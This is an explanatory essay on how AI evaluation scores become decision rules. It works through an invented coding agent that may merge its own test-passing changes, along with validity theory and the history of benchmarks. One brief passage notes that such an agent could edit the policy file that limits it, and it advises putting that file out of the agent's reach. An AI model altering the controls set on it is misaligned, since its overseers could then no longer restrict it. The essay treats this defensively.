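# Metrics as decision rules: what an evaluation score measures and what it may decide

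## What it means for a metric to make a decision

In AI evaluation, a metric is a procedure that turns the observed behaviour of a model or agent into a number, called the score. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor. Developers and buyers use scores to compare systems, to decide whether to release a new version to users and, increasingly, to decide what an agent may do unsupervised. These decisions often follow a decision rule, which is a fixed mapping from evidence to action, such as "release if the score is at least 78%". A gate is a decision rule that a system must pass before an action may go ahead. Saying that a metric "makes" a decision is shorthand for saying that people have agreed in advance to take whatever action the rule returns.

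School examinations work in the same way, and much of the vocabulary for thinking about scores comes from them. Suppose a school lets pupils move up a year if they answer at least 60 of 100 mathematics questions correctly. The exam and its marking scheme are the metric. The school wants to know about mathematical ability, which is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. It cares about ability because it wants the pupils who move up to cope with next year's work. Coping with that work is the target outcome, the real-world result that the decision should improve. The school cannot observe this outcome when it makes the decision, so it uses the exam score as a proxy, a metric that stands in for an outcome too slow, expensive or difficult to observe.

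Before relying on the exam, the school would want to know whether a pupil who sat it again would get about the same mark. This is reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter from the American professional standards for testing, treats variation from a different selection of questions or a different qualified marker as error. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of its construct. An exam can be reliable without construct validity, since a paper full of long word problems might give each pupil the same mark twice but mostly measure reading. The National Academies' *Tests as Measurements*, part of a study of school testing in the United States, says tests that decide promotion or graduation should meet professional standards of reliability,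 validity and fairness because those decisions greatly affect a student's later life.

Coding benchmarks have the same structure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each one, a model receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a patch. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark then runs the tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The score is the share of problems on which all these tests pass. The construct is coding ability. For a company that uses a coding agent, the target outcome is something like software that keeps working and stays cheap to maintain, which takes months to observe.

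One proxy can also stand in for another. A developer who wants to change a shared codebase opens a pull request, which the project's maintainers either merge into the main version or reject. A merge is probably a better sign of quality than passing tests. But *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, cites a finding from 1,210 merged bug fixes that a merge is a weak indicator of the quality of the code that follows it.

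### A coding agent that merges its own changes

The following sections use one invented case, with the same numbers throughout. A software company gives a coding agent 500 tasks. The agent's changes pass the tests on 400 of them, a pass rate of 80%. An engineer currently reads every change before it is merged. The company proposes to let the agent merge its own test-passing changes without human review if the pass rate is at least 78%. That threshold is 390 tasks, so the agent exceeds it by ten.

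A company would want this because code review can hold up software delivery. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations already rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, while only 14% reported clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so it may overstate the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes a setting under which its coding agent tries to merge a pull request once all checks pass, so the invented company is only adding a rule for when to turn such a setting on.

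The rule can make two kinds of error. In a false approval, the company grants merge rights to an agent whose unreviewed changes damage the product. In a false block, the company withholds merge rights from an agent that should have received them, and engineers keep reading changes that did not need review. The tests can make the same errors on individual changes, by passing a bad one or failing a good one.

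There is evidence for that lower level. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their judgements. False blocks looked much rarer. In a small check of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, maintainers found a valid change on only one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that project tests can be too strict because they were written to validate one particular fix, so another correct fix may fail them.

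The one-half figure should not be applied to current agents, because models have improved a great deal since, METR gave each agent a single attempt with no feedback, and many of the rejections concerned style and project conventions instead of broken code. The study's other finding may hold up longer. When METR resubmitted human-written changes that the projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so human review, the standard we would like to judge the tests against, is itself only a modestly reliable metric.

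### What the rule contains besides the score

Before the company can use an 80% pass rate to decide whether to merge a change, it has to list the options, set a threshold, judge how bad each kind of error would be, choose a default for when evidence is missing, and name a person who may override the result.

The options come first, because a rule can only choose among the actions someone has listed. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) maps a composite security score to three verdicts: "production" at 80 or more, "conditional" from 65 up to 80, and "not recommended" below 65. The invented company has only two options, full review or none, but it could have had more. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a tool in which a written policy sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the codebase, so billing code can need two people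 and test fixtures one. With such options, the same 80% might be more than enough for one folder and far too low for another.

Nothing in the test results justifies setting the threshold at 78% rather than 75% or 90%. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which examines the accuracy requirement in the European Union's AI Act, describes the choice of an acceptance threshold as the most evidently "techno-normative" part of evaluating performance. The choice is a value judgement about how far from ideal a system may be and still go into use. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating healthcare AI before deployment, describes its defaults as starting values drawn from the literature, which users should recalibrate for the case at hand.

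That judgement ought to depend on how much harm the errors do. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), which is aimed at banks, bases its minimum threshold on the harm a failure would do and the controls already in place to catch it. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a coding agent's weakness in one debugging task should block deployment depends on how often users encounter the weakness and how serious the consequences are. A pass rate measures neither. A change that garbles a log message and a change that deletes customer records each count as one failure if the tests catch them, and as one success if they don't.

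Evidence may also be missing or insufficient. RISED returns "inconclusive" when the confidence interval around a score (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) includes the threshold, and it treats that result as a sign that the test set is too small. A rule that makes no provision for such cases still has a default, which is whatever happens if nobody acts. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a cautious default. The code-hosting service's AI assistant cannot approve changes until an administrator enables that power, and an approval lapses if anyone adds further changes. The invented company has specified no such safeguards. If the vendor updates the model behind the agent next month, the 400 passes will belong to a system that the company no longer runs, but the proposed rule will still count them as current.

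GitHub lets administrators override the rule at the enterprise, organisation and repository levels. In Claude Approvals, anyone who can merge a policy file into the main branch can turn the tool on, and an organisation owner can turn it off everywhere. "Anyone" could include an agent, so a company that gives an agent merge rights should keep the file that limits the agent somewhere the agent can't merge changes.

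### Four uses of one score

People use the same 80% score for very different purposes and switch between them without noticing. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance, making it difficult or impossible to base decisions on the results. This section distinguishes four uses of a score.

| Use | What the company would be claiming | What it needs in addition |
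|---|---|---|
| Describing | The agent passes about 80% of tasks like these | Enough fresh, representative tasks |
| Ranking | It is better than a rival with a lower score | The same conditions for both, and a gap larger than chance |
| Predicting | Its changes will hold up in our codebase | Evidence linking test results to later outcomes |
| Authorising | It may merge without review | Evidence that acting on the rule does more good than harm |

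Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the reasoning behind a ladder of this kind. They draw on validity theory, the study in psychological testing of what must hold for a score to support a conclusion, and divide the reasoning from score to decision into separate inferences, each with its own conditions. Following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, they compare these inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failed inference can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold. For description, the conditions are largely statistical. The model must not have trained on the test items, and the items must be a large enough independent sample from one population.

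Ranking models requires stronger evidence than describing performance, as one of their cases shows. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 submitted models were built to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. The design gave good support for using the scores to describe how well each model predicted. But when researchers redrew the evaluation data at random, the top-ranked model for predicting school grades changed more than half the time, so the winner depended partly on chance in the sampling.

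A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores don't predict how well they will perform on new data. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a much-reused benchmark for image classification, by following the original method of collecting pictures to match the original data as closely as possible. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their order stayed the same. The old scores would therefore have identified the best model but given the wrong error rate for the new data. METR's study found a similar gap for code. The automated score was about 24 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers would merge the changes, after adjustment for how human-written changes fared. METR still regards benchmarks as useful for comparing models.

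Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a valid interpretation of a score does not alone justify using it to make decisions. The decision rule must also reflect the value of the possible results, treat relevant subgroups fairly, and avoid systemic effects worse than those of other rules. One such effect is the Goodhart effect, in which the link between a proxy and its target outcome weakens once people select or optimise on the proxy.

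Practitioners have reached similar conclusions. Chou and colleagues argue that evidence must be validated against its intended use, so a model for screening ideas need only separate promising ones from poor ones, while a model that supports launch decisions must reliably estimate the size of benefits and harms. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes requiring closer agreement between raters for scores that gate deployment (0.80, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect) than for exploratory work (0.67). EnterpriseVal lets a strong result on one metric make up for a weak one when the purpose is to rank systems, but not when a bank must decide whether to rely on a system. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) offers its scores for comparing versions and finding faults, but says domain experts should calibrate any threshold before it is used to block a release.

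Every review by GitHub's assistant now includes its assessment of whether a change is ready to approve. By default, that assessment only informs the person reading it. If an administrator turns approvals on, the assistant can submit an approval that counts towards the number required for a merge. The setting doesn't alter the code or the assistant; only the consequences of a mistaken assessment change. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* suggests testing the approval tool first in a mode where it posts its decisions but approves nothing, then enforcing those decisions once they match those of the human reviewers.

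The invented company has a score that describes its agent, and it wants to use that score to authorise the agent to merge changes. The agent may merge only changes that pass the tests, so the 100 failures would never have reached the codebase anyway. The risk lies in the 400 passes. The pass rate does not measure how many of those an engineer would have stopped, so it may not justify letting the agent merge changes, even though it meets the company's threshold.

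## How scores come to decide more than they measure

The invented company's proposal would increase the authority of its pass rate. A metric's authority is what people permit it to do to a decision: inform it, send it to review, block an action or approve one. Someone wrote this proposal down, so colleagues can object to it. But metrics often gain authority without a proposal, because people put an existing score to a new use without checking whether it is suitable.

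### From funding research to regulating products

Benchmarks began as a way to choose computers. Buyers ran the same program on several machines to see which suited them, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Their role in AI research owes a lot to a funding crisis. In 1966 a committee chaired by John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation research. Three years later Pierce published a letter that did even more damage to speech recognition. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), Liberman's obituary of the IBM speech researcher, quotes Pierce's complaint that researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything certain from them.

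Jelinek's group at IBM answered this by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data, using an automatic metric chosen in advance. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech recognition programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and applied the same idea to competing research groups. Every group worked on the same task with the same data and scoring procedure, an arrangement now called the common task framework. Liberman writes that DARPA's main motive at first seems to have been to persuade sceptics that the programme would avoid "glamour and deceit". Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the scores showed gradual progress, which helped DARPA justify stable funding for decades, even before the technology had a major commercial use.

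A funder could use the framework to see whether groups were improving on a chosen task, but the results did not show whether a system was good enough to use. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, warned that these laboratory evaluations relied on very strong assumptions. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, report that a colleague, Jack Godfrey, saw a large gap between systems' performance on standard academic tests and on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about.

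Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace how benchmarks became the dominant way of judging machine learning models, and how scientists in other fields now use them to support claims the benchmarks were not designed for.

Regulators also use benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, list where the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks. They expect benchmarks to play a significant role in showing that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Benchmarks will also help identify which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Benchmarking, which DARPA adopted to defend a research budget, may therefore affect which products companies can sell.

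### How a score gains authority

The simplest way for a score to decide more than it measures is for someone to use a research result to make a practical decision. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) says that benchmark scores now feed into procurement, investment and governance. For a more specific case, *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of five AI tools in use at a US hospital. The tools' accuracy figures came from comparing their outputs with experts' labels, and none of the five met the expectations those figures had created. Researchers can reasonably measure agreement with labels, but the hospital needed to know whether the tools would help its staff.

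Practitioners may be warier than this suggests. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. All groups used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions. The sample is small and was recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, so the study can't show how common this caution is. Even among these interviewees, a low score could stop a deployment, though a high score did not guarantee one. Mistaken rejections are hard to discover, because a model rejected early may never get the further testing that would reveal the mistake.

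A benchmark's name can also suggest more than its tasks support. GLUE, a well-known language benchmark, has "General Language Understanding" in its name. Orr and Kang (2024) point out in *AI as a Sport* that its tasks include recognising paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarks in this way turn limited technical performance into public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety". One of their examples is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions whose creators wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions". Branford and Kraft treat this claim as overselling, but it is much more modest than the benchmark's name, which a buyer is more likely to remember.

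The word "safety" matters most here because people use it to justify releases. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ren and others, which found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A new model can therefore get a better "safety" score largely because it is more capable, while serious safety problems remain. Ren's group calls it "safetywashing" when developers present such gains as safety progress. Loose definitions make this easier. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or none at all.

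Merging several scores into one index hides the differences that a particular user may care about. Church and Hestness describe how SPEC, a benchmarking body founded in 1988, helped computer buyers who faced a confusing mass of vendors' figures. Vendors ran a broad set of applications and reported the geometric mean of their speed-ups over a baseline machine. For *n* applications with speed-ups *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the index is

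(*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose one machine runs the first of two applications four times as fast as the baseline and the second at the same speed as the baseline. Its index is the square root of 4 × 1, which is 2. A machine that runs both applications twice as fast as the baseline also gets 2. A buyer who only needs the first application should choose the first machine, but both machines have the same index. SPEC also let vendors report each result separately, so a careful buyer could check those too. By 2019 MLPerf, a benchmark suite for machine learning hardware, was adopting the same scheme.

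Averages over test questions have this problem too. Branford and Kraft cite experiments in which an average over unevenly represented subjects hid a model's weaknesses in the rarer ones. The invented company's pass rate is also an average. If 450 of its 500 tasks were routine and 50 involved billing, the agent could fail every billing task, pass 400 of the routine ones and still score 80%.

Other numbers gain authority because a regulator collected them. California required companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not comparisons between companies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people still treat such data as evidence of relative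 safety. Companies chose their own vehicles and routes, so one that tested in heavy traffic could report more disengagements than a rival that tested a worse system on quiet roads. The reports also left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states.

US federal crash reports have a different limitation, which is that they don't include the number of miles driven. A company with a large fleet will tend to report more crashes than one with a small fleet, even if its cars are safer. Lin and colleagues contrast these counts with an early study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver, which compared crashes per mile with benchmarks for human drivers. The study is much better evidence for comparing safety, although it relied on mileage data from Waymo, which has an interest in the result.

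Finally, a provisional standard can become permanent because other people start to rely on it. In the early 1960s, two researchers at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people to compare methods of character recognition. Other laboratories asked for copies, and one of the researchers, Bill Highleyman, offered to mail the data to anyone who wanted it. He called it an "incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and said that a formal standard should be more complete. Orr and Kang found that the field overlooked those limits and adopted the data as its benchmark.

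A current example is RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether language models produce hateful or toxic text and scores their answers with an outside service, the Perspective API. Branford and Kraft say it has become the accepted standard for toxicity and part of larger test suites for responsible AI, despite known biases and the planned closure of the scoring service. Thresholds can also become entrenched. Eriksson and colleagues note that regulators use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models need more scrutiny, while newer techniques get more capability from less computation. A fixed threshold may therefore miss models that need scrutiny. On a smaller scale, the invented company's 78% would become entrenched if a second team copied it because the first team used it.

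### Why institutions prefer numbers

Benchmarks do not seem to have become less important as awareness of their flaws has grown. Branford and Kraft conclude that benchmarks' authority cannot come only from how well they measure. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, offer an explanation based on who needs the results. In what they call organic evaluation, scientists judge a piece of work over years, by reviewing it and then using or ignoring it. Scientists can weigh accuracy against simplicity, cost and theoretical interest, but the process is slow and gives outsiders no clear verdict. Formal evaluation fixes one or a few values in advance and measures them. It captures less, but funders can understand the result immediately and compare it across projects. Benchmarks are also cheap enough for developers to run regularly while they build a model.

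Numbers are also easier to defend than personal judgement. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials rely on rules of calculation especially when outsiders distrust their judgement. In one of his cases, the US Army Corps of Engineers formalised its cost-benefit analysis as rival agencies and business interests attacked its projects. DARPA's adoption of the common task framework fits this pattern, since DARPA was answering sceptics. A talk abstract published by AAAS (2011), the American science association, describes the method as having begun as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". If an AI release goes badly, a manager who approved it under a 78% rule can point to the rule instead of having to defend a personal judgement.

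In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how organisations that face audits build the records and controls that auditors can check, so that an audit may reassure people while revealing little about the quality of the underlying work. An AI developer could likewise prove that it ran every required benchmark without anyone asking whether those benchmarks are relevant to the decision.

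A good reply to these criticisms is that judgement without numbers has often been worse for people outside the favoured group. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to give high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to papers from others. In information retrieval, the study of search systems, papers with good numbers got high grades whatever school they came from. This is a participant's recollection about fairness between researchers, and it doesn't show whether a fixed rule decides more accurately than a person. But that fairness is a real advantage, and critics of benchmarks should say what would replace it.

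Shared tests also let outsiders challenge a claim. One early character recognition method had a published accuracy of 78.4%, but it scored 19.6% when the Bell Labs researchers reproduced it on their own data. The data differed, so the gap does not prove that the original figure was false, but it gave other researchers a reason to doubt how widely the method would work. Outsiders who cannot rerun a test have little more basis for disputing its score than for disputing an expert's opinion. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for replicating the results.

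### The review of about 100 studies

Eriksson and colleagues work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but their paper gives their own views, not the Commission's. They reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and grouped the criticisms of benchmarks under nine headings. Some concern the tests themselves, such as poor documentation, weak construct validity and a narrow focus on English text. Others concern how people use them, including commercial pressure, gaming and trusting a benchmark because many papers cite it. The remaining problems include old tests becoming outdated as models improve and risks that nobody has thought to test for.

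A high score can mislead even when nobody is cheating. An image classifier appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A hospital that trusted the original score might have bought a system that worked best on patients doctors had already diagnosed.

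The review concludes that quantitative benchmarks are currently "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the assurances that policymakers want. It attributes part of the problem to incentives, because researchers may mainly want to develop methods and companies want to sell products, while regulators need to know about effects on the public. It therefore calls for standard ways to assess whether a benchmark is trustworthy for a particular use, and warns against treating citation counts as a substitute.

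The review supports limiting what benchmarks may decide alone, but it doesn't show how often they lead to bad decisions. It started from well-cited critical papers, followed the citations, and kept only work mainly about the limitations of benchmarks, so it will contain many failures and few cases in which a benchmark worked well. Its conclusion also allows benchmarks to be used as one source of evidence among several.

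### Signs that a metric already decides

A company's policy may say that a score only informs its release decisions when in practice the score determines them. A first check is whether the company ever makes a decision that contradicts the score. Perfect agreement doesn't prove that the score determines the decisions, since a good metric and a careful reviewer will often agree. Stronger evidence would be that the company followed the score every time other information, such as a failed pilot or an engineer's objection, conflicted with it.

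A metric does more than inform a decision if a manager needs a written justification to release a model that scored below the threshold, but not one that scored above it. The same is true if a low score ends the investigation before anyone runs another test, a situation some of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed might recognise. Another warning sign is that staff refer to a result as "the safety score" but cannot say which tasks produced it, who chose the threshold or what evidence would make them change it.

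The invented company can check its review records before it changes anything. If its engineers have taken only a quick look before approving almost every change that passed the tests, the tests already determine what gets merged, and the proposed rule would make that official. If the engineers have regularly stopped such changes, their review does something the tests do not, and the company would lose it when it grants merge rights.

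## State the decision and what the score must show

The invented company should start by writing down the decision it wants to base on the pass rate. It could ask whether the current version of the agent should merge its own test-passing changes without an engineer reading them, or whether engineers should keep reading every change. This question names the system, the action and the alternative, while "Can we trust the agent?" is too vague. The score then has to show that the company would be better off merging those changes unread than paying engineers to read them. An 80% pass rate doesn't show that by itself, so the company needs an argument that connects the pass rate to that conclusion.

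Evaluators can help by stating which uses their results support. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) does this for 18 test items, many of which check whether a language model can tell a real instruction from one that appears in a quotation or document. The results may help researchers find faulty items and scoring rules, but Reynolds rules out using them to certify a model for deployment or rank vendors. If readers add their own costs or base rates, that is a new use and needs its own evidence.

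### What a score can be evidence for

In the simplest kind of validation, a tester compares scores with a criterion, an independent measure of whatever the tester cares about. An employer might give job applicants a test with wooden blocks and later compare their scores with how well the applicants do the job. The employer doesn't have to care about blocks, or about what the test measures, as long as the scores predict job performance.

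*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to validate a test when no criterion is fully adequate. In one example, test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, it matters that something else, such as academic ambition, could also explain the correlation.

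Further evidence can tell the two apart. In the example, the scores also correlate with fraternity members' ratings of how tense each student is (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that we can be fairly confident in the anxiety interpretation if the theory of anxiety explains the correlations that appeared and doesn't predict any that didn't.

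The company is more like the employer than the psychologist. It could ignore what coding ability is if it knew how often changes that passed its tests later caused trouble. But finding out would take months, and the nearest substitute, human reviewers' verdicts, is only modestly reliable. Without a fully adequate criterion, the company has to ask what its tests measure.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restated his 1989 definition of validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score. A test is therefore not valid in general, and the same score may support one action but not another. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes a similar definition from the American professional standards, which ties validity to "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests".

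Messick described two main ways a test can fail. It may be too narrow and miss part of what it is meant to measure, as when a company's tests never check whether code is secure. Or its scores may partly reflect something irrelevant, as when some readers already know the passage in a reading test or a model has seen the solution to a coding task during training. If someone wants to act on a score, Messick asked for evidence of what it means, and also for evidence that it is relevant to the particular purpose and that the benefits of using it there outweigh the drawbacks.

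He grouped the evidence under six aspects, which Reynolds uses as a checklist for AI evaluation. They cover whether the tasks represent the construct, whether test-takers solve them the way the tester assumes, whether the scoring fits the construct's structure, whether results carry over to other tasks and settings, whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts, and what happens when people use the scores.

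### Whether a harmful use makes a test invalid

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this broad view. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A bathroom scale is valid because heavier people compress its spring further. If an airline used the scale to set unfair fares, the fares would be wrong, but the scale would still measure weight. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh treat the question of when and how to use test scores as an ethical one, separate from what validity means.

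Messick is closer to this position than he may seem. Suppose a school holds back pupils who fail its mathematics exam, and those pupils then learn less than similar pupils who moved up. If many failed because the exam tested reading, the harm comes from a fault in the exam, and Messick would count it against the exam's validity. But if the exam correctly identified weak mathematicians and repeating the year did them no good, he would call this a problem of social policy. He wrote that bad consequences do not by themselves make a use invalid, although he wanted testers to study them as part of validation.

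In the second case, Borsboom and colleagues would say that the exam is valid and the school's decision is wrong. The educational measurement theorist Michael Kane would say that the school's use of the exam fails, because a decision rule has to serve its goal. They could all agree that the school should stop holding these pupils back. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that testing has suffered because the word "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it.

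How people use the word "valid" still affects what they fix. If a company calls its tests invalid whenever a release goes badly, its engineers may rewrite good tests when the real mistake was to skip review. If "valid" describes only the test, a vendor can truthfully call a benchmark valid, and a buyer may take that as support for a decision nobody has examined. It seems safest to judge both the interpretation of a score and its use, and to report the two judgements separately. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a bad use of a score doesn't necessarily discredit the interpretation.

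They regard the two accounts as complementary. Borsboom's account describes what must exist for a test to measure something, while Kane's describes how to justify a conclusion from the test's scores. For AI, Kane's is easier to apply. Hood (2009) argues in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* that a test can be valid in Borsboom's sense only if some version of scientific realism is true, roughly the view that the unobservable things in our best theories exist. Nobody has established that "coding ability" is a single thing inside a model that causes it to pass tests, but the company can assess its merge rule without knowing whether it is.

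### Kane's four inferences

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treats validation as writing an argument and then testing it. The tester writes a use argument, which sets out each inference leading from the test-taker's responses to the proposed use of the score, and the assumptions behind it. The tester then judges whether these inferences and assumptions are plausible. A driving test illustrates the four kinds of inference in a use argument.

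Scoring turns what the driver did into a mark. We assume that the examiner noticed the faults and applied the marking scheme correctly, and that the scheme combines faults sensibly. Messick raised this last point about an earlier example of Kane's, a test that placed students in either remedial algebra or calculus. A total score allows strength in some algebra skills to make up for weakness in others, and Kane had not examined whether it should.

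Generalisation means inferring from this mark what the driver would get on other versions of the test, with a different route, day or examiner. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, explains Kane's term "universe of generalisation" as the range of tasks the assessment might reasonably have included.

Extrapolation goes beyond that range. The examiner never sees the new driver unsupervised at night with noisy friends in the back, but the public cares about such journeys. More test drives of the same kind would make the mark more precise but show little about how the driver would handle those journeys.

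The last inference is the decision to grant a licence. It depends on how bad each error would be and on what else the authority could do, such as issue a restricted licence. An examiner could judge correctly how well someone drives and still apply a foolish rule for granting licences.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this approach to machine learning benchmarks in four steps:

1. Define the conclusion that you want to draw.
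2. State the conditions under which it would follow from the scores.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

They apply these steps to ImageNet, testing the conclusion that a model's error rate on ImageNet reflects its error rate on image classification generally. One condition is that the scoring must reflect what it means to classify images well, and the evidence for this is mixed. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although about 20% of the pictures plausibly deserve several. To compensate, the ImageNet Challenge counted a model as correct if the official label was among its five guesses. A model could therefore get full marks on a picture of a miniature schnauzer with the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

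Rankings carried over to the rebuilt ImageNet, and they carry over to other image collections much better than error rates do. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore drop the claim about error rates and keep a narrower one about rankings, which may be all a researcher needs to track progress.

### When evidence settles an action

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, offer a formal test of whether the evidence is sufficient for a decision. Let *s* be a candidate, such as an agent, a code change or a chemical compound. Let *E*(*s*) be the evidence that a benchmark records about it, and let *D*(*s*) be the action that the candidate actually calls for. The evidence settles the action if there is a rule φ such that

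*D*(*s*) = φ(*E*(*s*)) for every candidate *s*.

Such a φ exists exactly when no two candidates with the same evidence need different actions. If φ exists, candidates with the same evidence get the same action, because φ gives one output for each input. Conversely, if candidates with the same evidence always need the same action, we can build φ by mapping each possible piece of evidence to the action its candidates need.

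A score cannot settle a decision if two candidates with the same score call for different actions. For example, two coding agents might each pass 400 of the company's 500 tasks, but engineers would accept nearly all of one agent's passing changes and reject many of the other's. The company should treat these agents differently, but no threshold on the pass rate can separate them.

No statistic *T* = *h*(*E*) calculated from the evidence *E*, such as the margin above the threshold or a confidence interval, can separate them.

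1. If *T* settled the action, there would be a rule ψ with *D* = ψ(*T*) = ψ(*h*(*E*)).
2. Applying *h* and then ψ would then be a rule φ with *D* = φ(*E*), so *E* would have settled the action already.

Measuring the same thing more accurately doesn't solve the problem when a decision depends on something the benchmark misses. In a simulation, Mansouri and Arai assumed that a benchmark measured the properties it covered without error. In the setting where the decision depended most on something the benchmark missed, the evidence determined which action to take for only 45.4% of candidates.

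The exact condition is stricter than most decisions require, since one exception among a million candidates breaks it. Mansouri and Arai also give a weaker version. The evidence is good enough if, for each group of candidates with the same evidence, there is one action whose loss is within a chosen amount ε of the lowest achievable loss for every candidate in the group. Under this version, the company could merge all changes that pass the tests if the worst possible mistake were a garbled log message, but not if one of them might delete customer records.

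### What missing evidence costs

Mansouri and Arai replayed decisions on two public datasets whose right answers were already known. Tox21 records how chemical compounds behave in laboratory tests called assays. Seven assays provided the evidence for a decision that depended on an eighth, which involves the protein p53. JARVIS contains data on materials. The evidence was a model's prediction of a material's formation energy, and the decision depended on whether the material's band gap, a property that affects how it conducts electricity, was above 1 electronvolt.

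They compared two policies on held-out data. The first decided every case from the evidence alone, using the most common answer among known cases with the same or similar evidence. The second decided a case immediately only if all such known cases agreed (and, in Tox21, there were at least 50 of them), and sent the rest for the missing measurement.

| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| False decisions from the evidence alone | 1.19% | 20.3% |
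| Cases the cautious policy decided immediately | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| False decisions after measuring the rest | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Break-even cost of one measurement, as a share of the cost of a false decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The break-even cost is the number of false decisions avoided divided by the number of extra measurements. For every 100 materials in JARVIS, the cautious policy avoided about 20.2 false decisions and required about 97.5 measurements, so measuring is worthwhile if it costs less than about 20.7% of what a false decision costs. In Tox21, each measurement avoided far fewer false decisions, so it must cost much less to be worthwhile.

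The low error rate in Tox21 doesn't mean that the seven assays were good evidence, because one p53 result was much more common than the other. A policy that always guessed the common result would rarely have been wrong. In a separate audit of the same data, the best rule based on the seven assays made only about 15% fewer errors than that policy. The company's 80% needs a similar comparison. If engineers would accept almost every passing change, merging all of them would look accurate even if the tests had caught nothing.

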